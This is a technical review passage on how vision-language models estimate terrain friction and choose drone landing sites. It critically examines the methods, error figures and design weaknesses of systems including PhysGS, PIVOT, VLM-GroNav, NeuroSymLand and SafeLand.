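A mobile robot can photograph a surface from several angles, and a reflection that looks like water from one side may disappear from another. *PhysGS* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines such views into a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many small, blurred ellipsoids. A segmentation model divides each photograph into parts. For each part, GPT-5 lists one or more likely materials, estimates properties such as friction, and rates its confidence in each guess from 0 to 1.

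PhysGS combines the guesses by Bayesian updating, which means that it starts with a belief and shifts it as evidence arrives. For each material, it keeps a running total:

total = starting value + λ × sum of the confidences of all guesses that named this material.

The constant λ sets how much one guess counts. The probability of a material is its total divided by the sum of all the totals.

Suppose a patch of ground is either concrete or ice, both totals start at 1, and λ is 1. Three views then arrive:

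| Evidence | Total for concrete | Total for ice | Probability of ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| View 1: concrete, confidence 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 34% |
| View 2: concrete, confidence 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 29% |
| View 3: ice, confidence 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38% |

PhysGS also averages the friction estimates for each material, giving more weight to the confident ones. If GPT-5 estimated 0.6 in the first view and 0.5 in the second, the friction of the concrete is

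(0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.56.

If the estimated friction coefficient for ice were 0.1, the average would be 0.62 × 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.1, or about 0.39. PhysGS instead represents the two possibilities as a curve with one peak near 0.56 and another near 0.1. A cautious planner can then prepare for a 38% chance of ice instead of driving as though the coefficient were 0.39.

The method depends on GPT-5's confidence reflecting its accuracy, and on its mistakes differing between views. If GPT-5 mistakes ice for concrete in ten views, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, the total for concrete reaches 10 and the probability of ice falls to 9%. ZeST has the same weakness when it averages repeated scores.

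Chopra and colleagues tested the friction estimates on 30 samples of seven surfaces: concrete, pebbles, rocks, wood, rubber, carpet and laminate. They scored each estimate against the average friction that earlier researchers had measured for that type of surface. PhysGS was off by 0.126 on average, GPT-5 alone by 0.146 and the older GPT-4V by 0.129. PhysGS and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the other three error measures.

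These errors are more significant than they look because the correct answers range only from 0.31 for laminate to 0.62 for rubber. A program that ignored the image and always answered 0.5, the middle of the scale in the prompt, would be off by about 0.09 if the seven surfaces were equally common. None of the three systems clearly beat a constant answer on this test. However, all seven surfaces were fairly grippy, and a constant answer would do much worse on a test that included ice or wet algae. The models might also look better on such a test, but this would need to be checked.

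The friction test used single pictures, so it could not show whether combining views helps. The researchers tested this on a different task, estimating the weight of 100 consumer products. Combining views with Bayesian updating reduced the average error from 9.7 to 9.2 kilograms and barely changed the percentage error, but it made two other error measures slightly worse, so the case for it remains mostly theoretical.

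### Naming a material and knowing its properties

PhysGS relies on GPT-5 to identify a material from a picture and then to estimate a number for that material. Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, tested these abilities separately. They built 3D models of real places, dropped scanned household objects into them in a physics simulator, and turned the results into realistic videos. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. The test covered 56 VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1.

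The models averaged 42.6% on naming an object's material. On questions about physical properties, such as density, mass and stiffness, their averages ranged from 23.6% to 34.0%, close to chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 ranked highest overall but showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the other models. A system that recognises mud correctly may therefore still be poor at predicting how far a wheel will sink into it.

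Part of the gap may come from the test. Cavada and colleagues simulated the same object at several stiffnesses, and a stiff cushion looks like a soft one until something hits it. They also report no human scores, so we do not know how well a careful person would do. The models' better results on soft objects, which visibly deform on impact, support this explanation. Untouched ground shows no such deformation, but footprints and tyre tracks can give a robot the same clue.

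When the researchers blacked out the object in question, 12 of 31 models that accept video scored higher than before. These models were evidently answering from the words in the question, since one can guess the weight of a board game without seeing it. A landing system could fail in the same way if its prompt mentions a "warehouse roof" and the model relies on what is typical of warehouse roofs instead of the image. Engineers can check for this by hiding the surface and seeing whether the verdict changes.

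General benchmarks are little help in choosing a model for this work. Across 41 models, scores on eight popular tests of visual common sense correlated well with spatial reasoning scores in NewtPhys (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with scores for understanding materials (0.39).

### Comparing a model's scores with measurements

Simulated household objects are quite different from the ground a robot crosses in a wood. The most direct evidence about ground comes from PIVOT, a system Jiao and colleagues described in September 2026. They asked GPT-5 how hard a piece of ground would be to cross, then drove over it and measured how hard it was.

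In this system, GPT-5 receives five pictures made from lidar, which works in the dark, and no camera images. Two pictures show how strongly each point reflects the laser, and one of these highlights the ground being judged. The other three show the measured points from above, from the front and from the left. The prompt includes the robot's name and type, a wheeled Clearpath Warthog, and instructs GPT-5 to score expected power consumption, vibration and wheel slip from 0 to 1. Higher scores mean the ground is harder to drive on.

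While the robot drove, its sensors recorded the matching quantities:

- power: battery voltage × current, averaged over a short stretch of ground
- vibration: the strength of the shaking that the motion sensor registered, within a chosen band of frequencies
- slip: the difference between the commanded forward speed and the actual speed.

The data came from snow, asphalt, vegetation and woodland in different seasons. Jiao and colleagues compared scores with measurements using R², the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains. R² was 0.74 for power, 0.67 for vibration and 0.57 for slip.

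These results are strong, especially compared with the near-random answers in NewtPhys, but the tasks differ. NewtPhys requires a model to state a property of an object, while PIVOT requires only a relative score, and ranking asphalt below deep snow is easier than stating the stiffness of either. The measurements also cover only ground that the robot managed to cross, so they don't show how GPT-5 would score a pond or a bog.

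PIVOT combines the three scores into one, giving more weight to those that matched the measurements better:

weight of a score = its R² / (0.74 + 0.67 + 0.57)

difficulty = 0.37 × power + 0.34 × vibration + 0.29 × slip.

The weighting has little effect, changing the result by at most about 0.04 compared with a plain average of the three scores. The averaging matters more, because a low score on one quantity can offset a high score on another. If GPT-5 gives tall grass 0.4 for power, 0.3 for vibration and 0.3 for slip, the difficulty is 0.34. Smooth ice might get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, for a difficulty of 0.33, so the robot would treat the two as equally easy.

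The weights reflect how well GPT-5 predicts each quantity, not how dangerous it is. Slip gets the smallest weight, although it may be the most likely of the three to make a robot slide down a slope. A builder who copies this design should probably add a separate limit for each score, so that a very high slip score rules out the ground regardless of the other two.

### Letting the model overrule geometry

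In the field, PIVOT queries GPT-5 only about ground where its geometric planner has found no path. If the difficulty score is low, the software reduces the penalty for crossing that ground and the planner searches again. If it still finds no path, a person takes over.

Jiao and colleagues drove the 1,277-metre route five times over three days, about 6.4 kilometres in all, and compared PIVOT with a version that used only geometry:

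| Part of the route | Driven autonomously, geometry only | Driven autonomously, PIVOT | Interventions, geometry only | Interventions, PIVOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around buildings (319 m) | 85.2% | 96.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Grass (221 m) | 12.3% | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Woods (356 m) | 22.7% | 92.6% | 5 | 2 |
| Car park (381 m) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole route | 59.6% | 97.0% | 11 | 3 |

The gains came where plants blocked the lidar's view of passable ground. Queries and replanning increased the average lap time from 45 to 65 minutes. In the car park, where the geometric planner always found a path, PIVOT was no slower.

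The paper's summary gives the 11 and 3 interventions next to the total of 6.4 kilometres, which makes them look like totals for all five laps. The reported distances per intervention show otherwise. Jiao and colleagues calculate these by dividing the distance driven autonomously by the number of interventions, and the published figures of 69.2 and 412.9 metres come out only for a single lap:

- geometry only: 1,277 × 0.596 / 11 = 69.2 metres
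- PIVOT: 1,277 × 0.970 / 3 = 412.9 metres.

If the laps were alike, five laps involved about 55 interventions without GPT-5 and 15 with it. The proportional improvement is the same, but the robot needed help far more often than it seems on a quick reading.

PIVOT's three remaining stops, at a closed gate, a fallen branch and a human dummy, were all correct, and the trials recorded no case in which GPT-5 judged impassable ground to be passable. That is encouraging, but the robot met the same three obstacles on each lap, so its 15 correct stops are much weaker evidence than stops at 15 different obstacles would be.

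More evidence would be especially valuable here because GPT-5 in PIVOT can overrule the geometric software when it rejects ground. A mistake is then a false acceptance, and the robot drives into a stump hidden in the grass or a person lying there. This is riskier than using a VLM to reject ground that looks fine to the geometric software, such as a pond, where a mistake is usually a false rejection and the robot takes a detour. PIVOT therefore needs a correspondingly lower error rate.

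PIVOT also does not protect against ice or still water, because the geometric planner is likely to find a path across them, in which case PIVOT never queries GPT-5. A robot that must handle both tall grass and thin ice would have to query the model whether or not the planner finds a path, and would lose some of the speed that PIVOT keeps on easy ground.

### Learning from contact

PIVOT sets its weights before a mission, using measurements from contact with the ground. A robot can also use such measurements while driving to discover things that no image shows.

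Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues predict friction from the ground's appearance without a VLM. Each time their vehicle crosses a patch of ground, the system estimates the friction from how the vehicle moved and stores the estimate with a numerical description of how the patch looks. To predict the friction of new ground, it looks up past estimates and weights them by how similar the patches look. If similar-looking patches had high friction in some places and low friction in others, the prediction includes both values.

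The system also has to recognise when it has no relevant experience. It adds up the similarities between the new ground and all past contacts, calls the sum M, and computes

trust in past contacts = M / (M + κ).

The rest of the weight goes to a general prediction the system had before the drive. In the researchers' test on a real vehicle, κ was 2, so past contacts get 20% of the weight when the total similarity is 0.5 and 90% when it is 18.

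In a racing simulator with an icy stretch of track, the car at first drove onto the ice too fast and slid about 2 metres off its line. After several laps of updates, the error was about 0.5 metres. The car also crossed the stretch in 8.1 seconds instead of 9.3, because it entered more slowly and lost no time correcting a slide. But the controller used only the average prediction, so the test does not show whether keeping two possible values made the car safer. For the real off-road vehicle, the researchers only predicted motion in recorded drives over grass. After 18 measurements, the average prediction error over 2.5 seconds fell from 0.74 to 0.63 metres.

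Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-GroNav*, give measurements from contact to a VLM. GPT-4o first estimates how hard each type of terrain will be, using an aerial photograph and the weather. The robot then sets off and measures. A legged robot estimates how far its feet sink from the forces on its joints:

sinkage score = scaling factor × (S − S on concrete) / (S on loose sand − S on concrete),

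where S is the sum of the squared joint forces. A wheeled robot estimates slip by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far lidar shows it has moved. If the wheels have rolled 2 metres and the robot has advanced 1.5, the wheels are slipping.

The system matches each measurement with earlier pictures of the same patch, taken from above and from the robot's front camera. It adds these examples to GPT-4o's prompt, showing, for example, that the last five metres of grass were slippery. GPT-4o then revises its estimates for the terrain ahead without being retrained, and a planner picks a new route across the aerial photograph.

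The researchers ran ten trials in each of four places, with and without the examples from contact. They also tested CoNVOI, which uses a VLM but no measurements from contact:

| Terrain | Robot | With contact examples | Without them | CoNVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, dry grass, muddy grass | Legged | 10 of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Concrete, dry grass, sand | Legged | 10 of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Concrete, dry grass, muddy grass | Wheeled | 9 of 10 | 6 | 6 |
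| Concrete, snow, muddy grass | Wheeled | 9 of 10 | 5 | 6 |

The robots reached the goal in 38 of 40 trials with the examples and in 26 without them, the same total as CoNVOI. The aerial photograph and the new planner produced no overall gain by themselves, so most of the advantage over CoNVOI seems to come from contact. These totals again count only whether the robot reached the goal.

The approach requires ground where a robot can recover from a first mistake. On muddy grass, a robot that detects wheel slip can usually back out and pass that information to the model for judging the rest of the field, but it can't recover this way from deep water. The approach suits drones even less, since a drone's first contact with a surface is normally the landing itself. Elnoor and colleagues also use the last patch of ground to judge the next one, which works while the ground stays the same. If firm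 sand changes to quicksand of the same colour, the examples in the prompt will make GPT-4o more confident in the wrong answer.

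## Choosing a landing site: what the tests found

A drone can rarely test a surface by touch, so it has to judge a landing site from the air. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulators and on stored images, where a wrong answer does no harm. Ortiz and colleagues used a simulated city for one of the most complete tests, which they published in October 2025 and later revised.

### How the simulated drone lands

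The test takes place in a photorealistic city with moving cars and pedestrians, built with the game engine Unreal Engine 5. When an alarm forces the drone to land, it works in rounds:

1. A neural network called Depth Anything V2 estimates the distance to every pixel in a single downward photograph. Software looks for areas where the distance changes smoothly, drops the small ones and cuts out a rectangular crop around each of the others. If it finds none, it divides the photograph into quarters so that the VLM can at least choose a direction.
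2. The VLM receives up to five crops and ranks them from most to least suitable, with reasons.
3. Software takes the centre of the top-ranked crop, uses lidar to work out where that point is, and flies the drone above it.
4. The VLM receives a close-up from the new position and answers 1 to continue or 0 to cancel. A 0 starts a new round.
5. After a 1, the drone lands if it is within 5 metres of the surface. If it is higher, it descends part of the way and starts another round.

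The researchers first tested the parts of the system that don't use a VLM. In two test scenes, the crops overlapped the correct surface with IoUs of 0.87 and 0.60, and the drone ended up about a metre from its target. That error hardly matters in the middle of a large roof, but it could matter beside an air-conditioning unit.

The design discards part of the VLM's answer. In one run, GPT-5 approved a roof on the condition that the drone avoid a cluster of vents in the middle. But the software reads only the 1 that marks approval, and it aims for the centre of the crop. The centre can be a poor target even without vents, since the middle of a rectangle drawn around an L-shaped roof may not be on the roof. A safer design would ask the VLM to judge a patch about the size of the drone, or use a geometric program to find the clearest spot within the approved surface.

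### Two rooftops

Each of the two test scenes contained a clear roof and a roof cluttered with rubble or air-conditioning units. Ortiz and colleagues tested ranking and confirmation separately, with 20 runs of each. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer, and its average response time:

| Model | Scene 1: ranking | Scene 1: confirmation | Scene 2: ranking | Scene 2: confirmation | Response time |
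|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 95% | 100% | 75% | 15.2 s |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 16.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8 s |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% | 7.2 s |
| InternVL 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.6 s |

The failures in the confirmation columns seem to be false rejections. GPT-5 nano rejected good roofs because their tiles looked "shingled" or "uneven", and Mistral Large 3 mistook a roof for a brick or stone wall. If the close-up always showed the clear roof, as the description suggests, a program that answered 1 every time would have scored 100%, so the perfect scores don't show that GPT-5, Gemini or InternVL would cancel a landing on a bad roof.

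The ranking columns are more informative, because a model could fail there by preferring the cluttered roof, as GPT-5 nano did in 16 of 20 runs on the first scene. But 20 runs on one scene mostly measure whether a model is consistent, and two scenes give little basis for predicting how it would behave on a third.

The researchers also varied how much of the surroundings the VLM could see. They added a margin of 20%, 30% or 40% around each crop in the first scene, with these results:

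| Model | 20% margin | 30% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

InternVL went from always right to always wrong when the crop margin grew from 30% to 40%. At 40%, it described the clear roof as covered in a dense layer of objects. A wider crop includes neighbouring objects, and InternVL may have counted them as part of the roof. But GPT-5 nano improved to as much as 70% when it received the whole photograph along with the crops. An engineer who changes the crop size should therefore repeat the tests, even if the model stays the same.

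Ortiz and colleagues concluded that crops alone worked best. That may be true for telling a clear roof from a cluttered one, because the crop contains everything the model needs. It is less likely to be true for semantic hazards. A tight crop of empty tarmac could show a rooftop car park or a motorway, and the ramps and traffic that would distinguish them are outside the crop. The two-roof scenes could not reveal this weakness because neither roof had a semantic hazard.

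Next, the researchers ran the whole system in both scenes, 20 times for each level of context. The drone could now also choose other surfaces, and a landing counted as a success only if the site was flat, free of people and objects, and away from traffic, edges and water. GPT-5 succeeded every time. GPT-5 mini's success rate stayed above 90%, with a few failures near piers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was at least 80% in all conditions. Mistral Large 3 did worst and often landed on roads. The researchers did not run the whole system with InternVL because of hardware limits.

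They then added fog and rain, again with 20 runs for each combination:

| Model | Scene 1: fog | Scene 1: rain | Scene 2: fog | Scene 2: rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 50% | 90% | 35% |

Fog hardly affected GPT-5 and Gemini. Mistral scored 30% in fog in one scene and 90% in the other, so the scene apparently mattered at least as much as the weather. Fog may have helped in the second scene by hiding the roof texture that Mistral had mistaken for a wall, but the researchers did not test this.

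GPT-5 was the most reliable model and also the slowest, taking an average of 25.8 seconds to answer a query. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time, so a road that is empty in the photograph can be busy by the time the model answers. Each round uses two queries, and safe landings in the later, city-wide test took 2.2 rounds on average. With GPT-5, that means almost two minutes of waiting, which a drone with a failing battery may not have. Gemini 2.5 Flash would need about 17 seconds for the same number of queries, and its ranking and confirmation scores with plain crops were as good as GPT-5's.

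### Twenty starts across the city

For the harder test, Ortiz and colleagues released the drone from 20 points spread evenly over the city. They used GPT-5 with plain crops, which had succeeded in every clear-weather run of the two-roof scenes. The drone landed safely in 15 of the 20 runs, each time on an open roof.

In two of the five bad outcomes, GPT-5 approved roofs crowded with air-conditioning equipment. In two more, the drone landed on a highway. In the fifth, the system used all ten permitted rounds and forced a landing.

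The paper describes one highway landing round by round. The drone started above an area with few flat surfaces, and GPT-5 chose an empty stretch of highway but noted that traffic might come. A vehicle arrived while the drone was flying over, and GPT-5 cancelled the landing after seeing the close-up. In the second round the road was clear again, so the drone began to descend. GPT-5 reached the same verdict in the third round, but cancelled again in the fourth when another vehicle appeared. In the fifth, it chose the highway despite a vehicle on it, because the alternative was a cluttered car park. The road happened to clear as the drone approached, and the drone landed.

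GPT-5 detected traffic twice on the second look, but this check could only show whether a vehicle was there at that moment. GPT-5 had mentioned the risk of oncoming traffic in the first round, but the system could not turn that remark into a rejection. In its final approval, GPT-5 advised the drone to "remain vigilant for any approaching vehicles during descent", but no component could act on this advice because the downstream software reads only the 1 that signals approval.

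The run that timed out began in a similar way. For six rounds, GPT-5 selected parts of a highway and then cancelled because of vehicles. The drone then reached a roof with pipes and vents. GPT-5 rejected it twice, although its second explanation mentioned several open patches of gravel large enough for a small drone. In the ninth round it approved another roof and the drone started down. In the tenth it cancelled because it wrongly identified two birds near the landing point. The researchers think it had misread some pipes.

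This hallucination caused a false rejection, while the two cluttered roofs and two highways were false acceptances. A stricter rule might have prevented the highway landings, but it would also have made the timeout more likely. Measuring the depth of the supposed birds, or flying away from the highway after the second failure instead of the sixth, might have prevented the timeout. Ortiz and colleagues recommend searching farther away when the first view contains nothing suitable, unless the emergency leaves no time.

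The prompt was partly to blame. It required the VLM to select a surface every time, and to pick the least risky if none was safe. When the only options were a highway and a crowded car park, GPT-5 had to choose one. It could cancel at the confirmation stage, but the researchers told it to do so only on clear evidence of danger, and to confirm anything that looked flat, unobstructed and free of people. An empty highway meets all three conditions. Ortiz and colleagues write that GPT-5 overrode an instruction to avoid highways, but the prompts printed in their appendix contain no such instruction. The researchers therefore graded the landings by a stricter standard than the one they gave the model.

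The prompt also told the VLM to ignore shadows, surface textures, tile patterns and colours unless they clearly indicated an obstruction. This is a reasonable remedy for models that reject every shingled roof, but texture and colour are often the only visible signs of ice, mud, moss or a fragile skylight. The simulated roofs presumably bore the drone's weight whatever they looked like, so the test could not show which hazards the instruction would make the VLM miss on a real roof.

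The result fell from 100% in the two-roof scenes to 75% over the city because the city candidates sometimes included no good roof, and the system had to recognise that and look elsewhere. In the two-roof scenes, a good roof was always in view and the model only had to prefer it. A test that always includes a safe roof cannot measure whether a system will reject every candidate and keep looking when none is safe.

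### Choosing sites from maps and satellite images

A drone could avoid some of these searches if it already knew where the good sites were. The Potsdam study described earlier takes this approach, choosing among sites across a whole city from images taken in advance. Another version of that study, *Semantically Aware UAV Landing Site Assessment from Remote Sensing Imagery* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested three older models on images of Potsdam and Nanjing, China. It also released a benchmark, Emergency Landing Site Selection (ELSS), with 500 image patches, half from each city. The patches come with nearby places from a map and safety labels that experts assigned using international guidelines for drone risk.

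The system works in three stages. First, a segmentation network marks ground of a suitable type, and software checks the result against a map. The software then looks for the middle of large open areas by giving every location a score. It adds up the suitable pixels around the location, each weighted by

weight = 1 − (dx² + dy²) / (2d²),

where dx and dy are the pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the location, and d is half the width of the square window. A pixel at the centre counts fully, and one at the corner counts for nothing. The middle of a field therefore scores higher than its edge or a scatter of small lawns.

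In the second stage, the software crops the image around the highest-scoring location and asks a VLM whether the surface is smooth and free of obstacles. If the VLM answers "safe", the software blocks out the surrounding area so that the next proposal is elsewhere. If the VLM answers "unsafe", the software only reduces the scores nearby, because a usable spot may be close by. But the VLM may then have to judge several overlapping views of the same hazard, and each view is another chance to accept it by mistake.

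People then labelled the proposed sites as suitable or unsuitable, so that the researchers could score the VLMs' answers:

| Model | Potsdam: precision | Potsdam: recall | Nanjing: precision | Nanjing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Vision-Pro | 90% | 82% | 85% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 86% | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen-QVQ-max | 82% | 72% | 66% | 94% |

A program that accepted every proposed site would have had a precision of 57% in Potsdam and 63% in Nanjing, because those were the shares of suitable sites. Qwen's precision of 66% in Nanjing is barely better, and it implies that Qwen accepted roughly four in five of the unsuitable sites. Qwen also accepted 74% of locations picked at random. Hua and colleagues attribute this to overconfident readings of blurry images.

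The Nanjing images are six times coarser than the Potsdam ones. Doubao rejected many more suitable sites in Nanjing than in Potsdam, while Qwen accepted sites more readily. The cities differ in other ways too, so image quality may not fully explain these changes. Even so, an engineer cannot assume that a model will judge sites more strictly when image quality drops.

Newer models were not always better either. In the Potsdam results given earlier, Grok-4.20 scored well below GPT-4.1 on both precision and recall, and Claude Opus 4.6 had higher precision than GPT-4.1 but much lower recall. This comparison assumes that both versions of the study used the same labelled sites. The share of suitable sites was 57% in both, which suggests that they did.

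In the third stage, a VLM ranks the surviving sites using the image, nearby places from a map, the time, the weather, local events and safety rules. To test this, the researchers assembled 200 queries with four sites each. An answer counted as right if it identified both the best and the worst site, and as false if it contained a critical ranking error:

| Method | Potsdam: right | Potsdam: false | Nanjing: right | Nanjing: false |
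|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68% | 11% | 67% | 8% |
| Without nearby places from a map | 40% | 28% | 44% | 27% |
| Random ranking | 11% | 33% | 11% | 33% |

The remaining answers fell into a third category, which the paper describes as cases with no confident decision. More than half of the random rankings also fell into this category. Uncertainty can't explain those, so the category must also include rankings that were partly right.

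Without the map data, the VLM made critical errors almost as often as the random ranking. It got the whole answer right much more often than random, so the images did help, but they did little to prevent the worst mistakes. Much of the system's information about schools and petrol stations evidently came from the map. This is a good reason to give a landing system a map, but weaker evidence that the VLM can recognise such places from above, particularly since the people who labelled the queries may have relied on the map data themselves.

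Hua and colleagues also report a much lower false rate of 5%. They attribute most of the remaining errors to details of timing, such as opening hours, and reach 5% by excluding 80 queries, or 40% of the benchmark, as edge cases. But hazards that depend on the time of day are a main reason to use this system, as the paper's own example of a school playground illustrates. The researchers also appear to have chosen the exclusions after seeing the results, and a drone in an emergency cannot avoid edge cases. The 5% would be meaningful if the system could identify these cases by itself and abstain, but the study does not test that, so the 11% and 8% rates are the ones to use.

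Even those rates describe sites as they looked when someone photographed them. A satellite image of an empty car park does not show whether it is empty today, so the VLM's second-stage check for people and vehicles is of little use for an actual landing unless the drone looks again on arrival. Working from stored images is faster, however. Hua and colleagues suggest preparing a risk map of the whole region in advance, so that the drone would need only a quick lookup during the emergency instead of a long series of queries.

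### Giving the language model a smaller job

Two other systems use language models but do not let them choose the site from a picture. *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025) starts with a landing target that is already fixed and uses a language model to decide how much room to leave around obstacles. A small network called BLIP describes the camera image in a short sentence. Software then looks up the most relevant entries in a safety database, which lists the distance and height to keep from each kind of obstacle. A small language model reads these entries and returns whether the obstacle can move and the minimum safe altitude. An ordinary controller plans a path consistent with both.

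The researchers ran 50 simulated landings with a humanoid figure moving unpredictably near the target. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within half a metre of the target and never came within a metre of the figure. The controller alone succeeded in 34% of trials. Adding a language model without the database lowered the success rate to 6%, because incoherent answers disrupted the controller. With both the language model and the database, the rate was 96%. In a second experiment, the full system's success rate was 94% in an open field, 80% at the edge of a forest and 74% in a town.

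The fall from 34% to 6% means that connecting a poor language model to a controller was worse than using none. The rise to 96% is harder to attribute to the model's reasoning, because the prompt tells the model to copy two values from the retrieved text. Most of the safety knowledge therefore comes from the people who wrote the database. A lookup table with an object detector might have done as well, but Cai and colleagues did not test one.

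Cai and colleagues compared four language models. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered in 1.45 seconds and succeeded in 94% of trials, while the 3-billion version took 2.25 seconds and succeeded in 60%. They attribute the lower success rate to the longer delay. Delay cannot be the only cause, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was only 0.06 seconds slower than the best model and succeeded in 70%. The researchers also report that the Qwen models made more formatting errors, which may explain some of the difference.

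NeuroSymLand goes further and removes the language model from the flight altogether. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning*, used OpenAI's o3 to draft safety rules in advance, and people reviewed the results and asked for changes. In flight, a small segmentation network divides the image into regions such as grass, water or person. Software records how the regions relate to each other, for example that a paved area is near a wall, and attaches a probability to each fact. It then applies the rules. One of them marks a paved area as hazardous if a person is near it, with the strength

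strength = P(area is paved) × P(object is a person) × P(they are near each other).

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying them gives a strength of 0.36. An engineer can see which rule rejected a site and change what counts as "near" without retraining anything. But because the probabilities are multiplied, a half-hidden person counts for less than a clearly visible one. If the network is only 30% sure that a shape is a person, rather than 80%, the strength falls to 0.135.

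The researchers tested NeuroSymLand in 72 simulated scenes, and counted a success when the chosen point fell inside a zone that people had marked as safe:

| Method | Chose a site | Chose a safe site | Chose an unsafe site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSymLand | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Same scene description, handwritten rules | 71 | 58 | 13 |
| PEACE (segmentation with adaptive prompts) | 72 | 57 | 15 |
| SegOpticalFlow (segmentation and image motion) | 63 | 53 | 10 |
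| SafeUAV (small depth and segmentation network) | 72 | 47 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision (small VLM) | 72 | 37 | 35 |

NeuroSymLand found more safe sites than any other system, but SegOpticalFlow made one fewer unsafe choice than NeuroSymLand because it gave no answer in nine scenes. Which is better depends on whether the drone can keep searching. Counting only the safe sites found favours systems that always answer.

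Qian and colleagues attribute all 11 of NeuroSymLand's unsafe choices to errors by the segmentation network. In one scene, the network labelled pipes as ground suitable for landing and the concrete around them as water, and the rules could not correct this. Phi-3.5 Vision is a small model from 2024, so its poor result is weak evidence about current VLMs. The researchers chose it as a model that could run locally, but it ran out of memory on the drone computer they used. NeuroSymLand took about a second per image on the same computer, and the rules accounted for only 2% of that time.

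Explicit rules can use only the categories they define. NeuroSymLand has a category for paved areas but none for roads, and the rules printed in the paper treat a paved area as suitable unless something such as a car or person makes it hazardous. An empty highway would probably pass, as it did with GPT-5. The printed rules also list only paved areas, dirt and grass as landing surfaces, so they would exclude the roofs on which GPT-5 made all its safe landings. People can correct both problems by adding categories and rules, but they have to anticipate the need for them.

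### Real footage and real aircraft

*See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) tested a VLM in conditions closer to a real delivery, using 120 frames selected from drone footage of three suburban gardens in Virginia. The task was to decide whether a marked pad was clear enough to drop a package on, and to find another spot if it was not. The system combines a depth estimate with DINO-X, a detector that searches for a given list of objects. OpenAI's o3 examines the scene, revises the list and judges whether the pad is clear enough.

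The verdict was right 95.8% of the time from a single frame and 97.5% from five consecutive frames. DINO-X was right only 48.3% of the time when it used a standard list of ten kinds of object and flagged the pad if any of them overlapped it, but 91.6% of the time when it had a complete list of everything in the scene. Most of the improvement came from knowing what to look for, and o3 can work that out without a person writing a list for every garden. o3 could also judge that people standing around the pad made it unsafe even if nobody was on it.

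The researchers also measured how well different methods mapped the danger. The table gives the share of truly unsafe pixels that each method found, and the share of the pixels it marked as unsafe that really were:

| Method | Unsafe pixels found | Marked pixels that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 62% | 97% |
| o3 alone, drawing boxes | 68% | 71% |
| Depth, DINO-X and o3 together | 87% | 91% |

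The combination was clearly better than its parts, but it still labelled 13% of the unsafe pixels as safe. Ghazanfari and Wei processed recorded video, so no drone acted on the results. The frames also came from only three gardens and closely resemble each other. They suggest running o3 about every 15 seconds, which would miss a child or dog that ran onto the pad between checks unless a faster detector was also running.

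Roads remain a problem in tests on real images. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) describes a system without a language model, which its developers tested on footage from a DJI Mavic drone. The system treats a road as a potential landing zone until it detects a vehicle there. It chose open grass in 94% of the test frames, but where no grass is available, it would accept an empty road even if a car were about to arrive.

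The best evidence from real landings also comes from a system without a VLM. In *SafeLand*, Gross, Greiner and colleagues (2026) trained a segmentation network on seven public collections of aerial images and flew 60 field tests at industrial, urban and rural sites, starting from heights of 25 to 100 metres. In some tests, people deliberately walked into the landing area. The system landed successfully 95% of the time and never failed to detect a person.

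SafeLand handles uncertainty about people much more cautiously than NeuroSymLand. If the network predicts a person anywhere, the system sets the probability of a person there to 1 and keeps it at 1 until it detects something else in the same place. It checks the site repeatedly on the way down. Below 5 metres it checks only for moving objects, pausing for five seconds if it finds one and climbing away if the object stays. At 2 metres it commits to landing. These late checks are possible because the system responds in under a second, whereas a drone that had to wait 26 seconds for GPT-5 could not make them.

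SafeLand's success rate is not directly comparable with the 75% from the simulated city, because SafeLand's designers choose in advance which types of ground are acceptable, such as grass, dirt and gravel. The system therefore does not assess whether a particular roof or road is suitable. It also assumes flat ground, and its network was weak on miscellaneous obstacles, with an IoU of 0.39. A drone over a park could reasonably use this design alone. Over a dense city centre with no grass, a drone would need a VLM or a good map to find other options, but could still use SafeLand's fast checks during the descent.

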